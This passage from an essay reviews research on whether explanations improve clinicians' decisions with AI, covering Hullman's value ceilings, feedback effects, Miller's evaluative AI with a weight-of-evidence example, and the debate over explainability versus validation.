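In medicine, the account suggests explaining facts that are slow to find but quick to confirm. If an assistant reports that a patient once reacted badly to penicillin and links to the relevant note, the doctor can confirm it in seconds, while searching the whole record might take half an hour. But the doctor would still have to open the link, and in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who received an explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

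The account can also become too flexible, because a defender could attribute any failure to the explanations being hard to check. For example, explanations did not help in Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, even though the puzzles were hard enough that students working alone solved only about a quarter of them. To avoid this problem, researchers could first time people on doing the task alone and on checking the explanation, and then see whether explanations help most where checking saves the most time.

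### Whether people have missed information

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman asks how much an explanation could possibly help. The post summarises her paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, which starts from an ideal decision-maker who knows how every combination of findings relates to the outcome. This person would gain nothing from a feature attribution, because it contains no information about the patient that they don't already have. The software computes it from the patient's data and the prediction.

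Real doctors are not ideal, and an attribution can help them use more of the information in the data, as it did for the psychologists in Kelly and colleagues' study who had overlooked a patient's phobia. An explanation can also inform people directly if it includes the probability that the prediction is correct, and Hullman finds it odd that researchers often don't count giving this probability as explainable AI.

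Hullman and colleagues define three measures. In an invented example that illustrates them, 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia and a doctor has to decide whom to treat.

| Who decides, and with what | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who knows only that 30% have pneumonia | 70 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees only the doctors' own judgements | 86 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees the judgements and the full record | 90 |

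The theoretic value of explanation is the most that information about individual patients could add, here 90 − 70, or 20 decisions. The potential complementary value is the most that the record could add to the doctors' own judgements, here 90 − 86, or 4 decisions. The behavioural value is the improvement researchers measure when they give doctors the explanation.

These ceilings may explain why the average gain over AI alone is so small. If the AI's answer already raises the doctors from 86 correct decisions to 89, even a perfect explanation of the same record can add only one more. The lack of a significant gain in an experiment would then be due to the task, not the explanation. Haag's 0.09 is reported without such ceilings, so we can't tell whether explanations delivered most of the possible gain or very little of it.

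On this account, explanations should help most where the record contains a lot that people have overlooked and that the AI's answer alone doesn't convey. Researchers can estimate this before recruiting anyone to try the explanations, as long as they have enough past cases with known outcomes and some doctors' unaided judgements. But nobody has access to an ideal decision-maker, so researchers have to use a statistical model instead, and a model that fits the past cases too closely will make the ceiling look higher than it is. Hullman acknowledges this problem and says the paper offers methods for dealing with it.

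A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee that people will reach it. The doctor might still weigh the right finding wrongly after an explanation draws attention to it. So this account is better at ruling out hopeless experiments than at predicting which of the others will succeed.

### Whether people get feedback

Perhaps people need practice to learn when an explained answer is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. In that meta-analysis, people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations did not change this.

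Berger and colleagues noticed that the typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies had groups who were told the right answer after each case. The table compares results for explained advice with and without this feedback. A positive number means that people and AI together did better than either did alone, so these figures are not on the same scale as Haag's.

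| Explained advice | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, and Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback has a positive effect at 97%. They found no evidence that feedback mattered when people received no explanations. They suggest that an explanation points people to the relevant features of a case, and that feedback then teaches them which features go with the AI's mistakes.

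However, the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. The few studies that gave feedback may have used easier tasks or better explanations. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. also gave feedback after each decision, and neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the AI's output alone.

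A fair test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and follow them over a few hundred cases. If Berger and colleagues are right, the benefit of explanations should grow over time among people who get feedback. A good extra condition would be the rigged heat map that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever the AI is wrong. Readers can't use this map to verify an answer, so Fok and Weld's account predicts that it won't help at first. With feedback, people could soon learn to reject answers that come with highlighted punctuation.

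Some clinicians could get this kind of feedback more easily than others. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma takes a biopsy, and the result could appear next to the AI's original explanation. But nobody removes the moles that both the doctor and the AI consider harmless, so the dermatologist would rarely learn about melanomas they both missed.

### Whether the AI should recommend anything

The accounts so far assume that the AI gives an answer and then explains it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is the mistake and asks readers to imagine two advisers. Bluster always announces a decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but most AI systems that support decisions work like Bluster.

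Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which software works like Prudence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support it and which count against it, and could then ask the same about heart failure. Miller argues that this fits how experts think, because research suggests that they quickly come up with a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. People also can't fixate on a recommendation if they aren't given one. Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, which would exclude much of emergency medicine.

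One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a finding favours a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have low oxygen, compared with 20% of patients without it. Low oxygen then has a weight of log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10 with natural logarithms, and supports a diagnosis of pneumonia. If 30% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without it have a normal white cell count, that finding has a weight of log(0.30/0.60), or −0.69, and counts against pneumonia. If the two findings are independent apart from their link to pneumonia, their weights add up to 0.41, so together they multiply the odds of pneumonia by 1.5.

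Miller's paper contains no new experiment, but *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested software that shows people the weight of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, though they under-relied on it slightly more often. The imaging review describes a small medical study of a similar idea. Ten clinicians saw one explanation for a diagnosis and one against it, and were more accurate than with a standard prediction.

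These results are encouraging, but evaluative AI may withhold the AI's answer, which produced most of the gain in Haag's meta-analysis. Withholding it does little harm if the doctor and the AI are about equally good. If the AI is much better, as in the experiment where clinicians estimated the age of a fetus, withholding its answer would probably lead to worse decisions. Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and Sporsem and colleagues note that people may prefer a simple recommendation. An experiment comparing the two designs at several levels of AI accuracy could resolve much of this uncertainty. Miller's approach should do best when the AI makes many mistakes and gradually lose its advantage as the AI improves.

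### Explanations or well-validated models

If explanations add so little to decisions, clinicians may not need them, as Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. In their view, the explanation methods of the time could not reassure a doctor that a particular output was right, and thorough validation was a more direct way to make AI safe. They warned against requiring explanations for medical AI.

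Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one over six years. The main sceptic, the philosopher Alex London, points out that medicine often relies on treatments that good trials show to work, even though nobody fully understands their mechanisms. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk.

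Critics reply that a drug trial is a poor comparison. A drug's effects usually carry over from one hospital to another, while a model can fail on slightly different data. One critic cites software for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Another objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works but does know the reasons for prescribing it to this patient, whereas the doctor doesn't know which factors led to an unexplained AI output.

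Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with the sceptics, except about systems that act on their own. They argue that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as doctors compare patients with participants in a drug trial. This comparison requires the hospital to know how the developers built and tested the model, but not why it produced each output. They also note that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

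The experiments support them on the narrow question of what a clinician needs at the bedside. In Thailand, a heat map would not have fixed the lighting in the images, but a trial run in the hospital would have revealed the problem. Clinicians in the Michigan experiment had heat maps showing that the model relied on bones, but their accuracy still fell by about nine points.

But validation can also miss dangerous errors. The 1990s pneumonia project produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and more testing at the same hospitals would have confirmed it. The researchers found the danger by reading the rule, before any doctor had used it to send a patient home.
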